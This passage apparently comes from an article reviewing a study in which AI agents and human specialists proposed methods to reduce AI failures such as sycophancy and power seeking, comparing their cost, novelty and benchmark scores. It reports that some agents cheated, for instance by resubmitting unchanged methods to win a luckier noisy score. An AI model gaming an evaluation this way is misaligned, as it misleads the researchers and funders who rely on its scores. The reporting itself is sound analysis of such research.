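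Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. Only the agents could revise their methods after seeing the scores. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had noisy scores, the top one would look better than it was by more than 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Some agents tried to exploit this noise. Of 1,601 methods, 39 were flagged for cheating, and 26 of those were unchanged methods resubmitted in the hope of a luckier score. The improvements on the unseen benchmark are better evidence that the methods work, but they don't correct the comparison with people. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Anthropic.

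Still, the agents made it much cheaper to try many methods. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents running for 48 hours would cost about $960, or about $6 for each of 150 methods, not counting the processors used for training. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so one person's eight hours cost $1,200 and produced one idea. Weitzman saw the processing of potential ideas as the limit on growth, and the agents did this quickly.

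But they did not explore very widely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variants of one approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained on preferences between answers, an approach that goes back to Bradley and Terry. Chen and colleagues attribute this narrowness to the dominant literature on each problem. Exploring more widely was not associated with better scores, and runs that started from a human idea did no better than the others.

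The researchers also tried accepting only methods that a language model rated sufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and its score on the original benchmarks was at least as good as before in both cases. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. With one run for each failure, the experiment provides little evidence about whether novelty helps in general, but it shows that a funder could instruct agents to look beyond the standard methods.

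The human ideas scored only 36 and 41 for novelty, slightly lower than the ideas the agents produced without any such instruction. But all 28 people had already written a paper on at least one of the failures, so the study compared agents with specialists. It provides no evidence about what a neuroscientist or an economist would have proposed. It also did not test whether agents can use an idea from a distant field, since a method can be novel without such an idea.

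Cheap trials are also most useful where a good test exists, and these ten failures were chosen partly because they have public benchmarks. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, so each trial would be slow and expensive however many agents were available. For questions that are hard to check, such as whether a theoretical argument for debate is sound, Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. If agents produced 150 such arguments in two days, people would still have to check each one.
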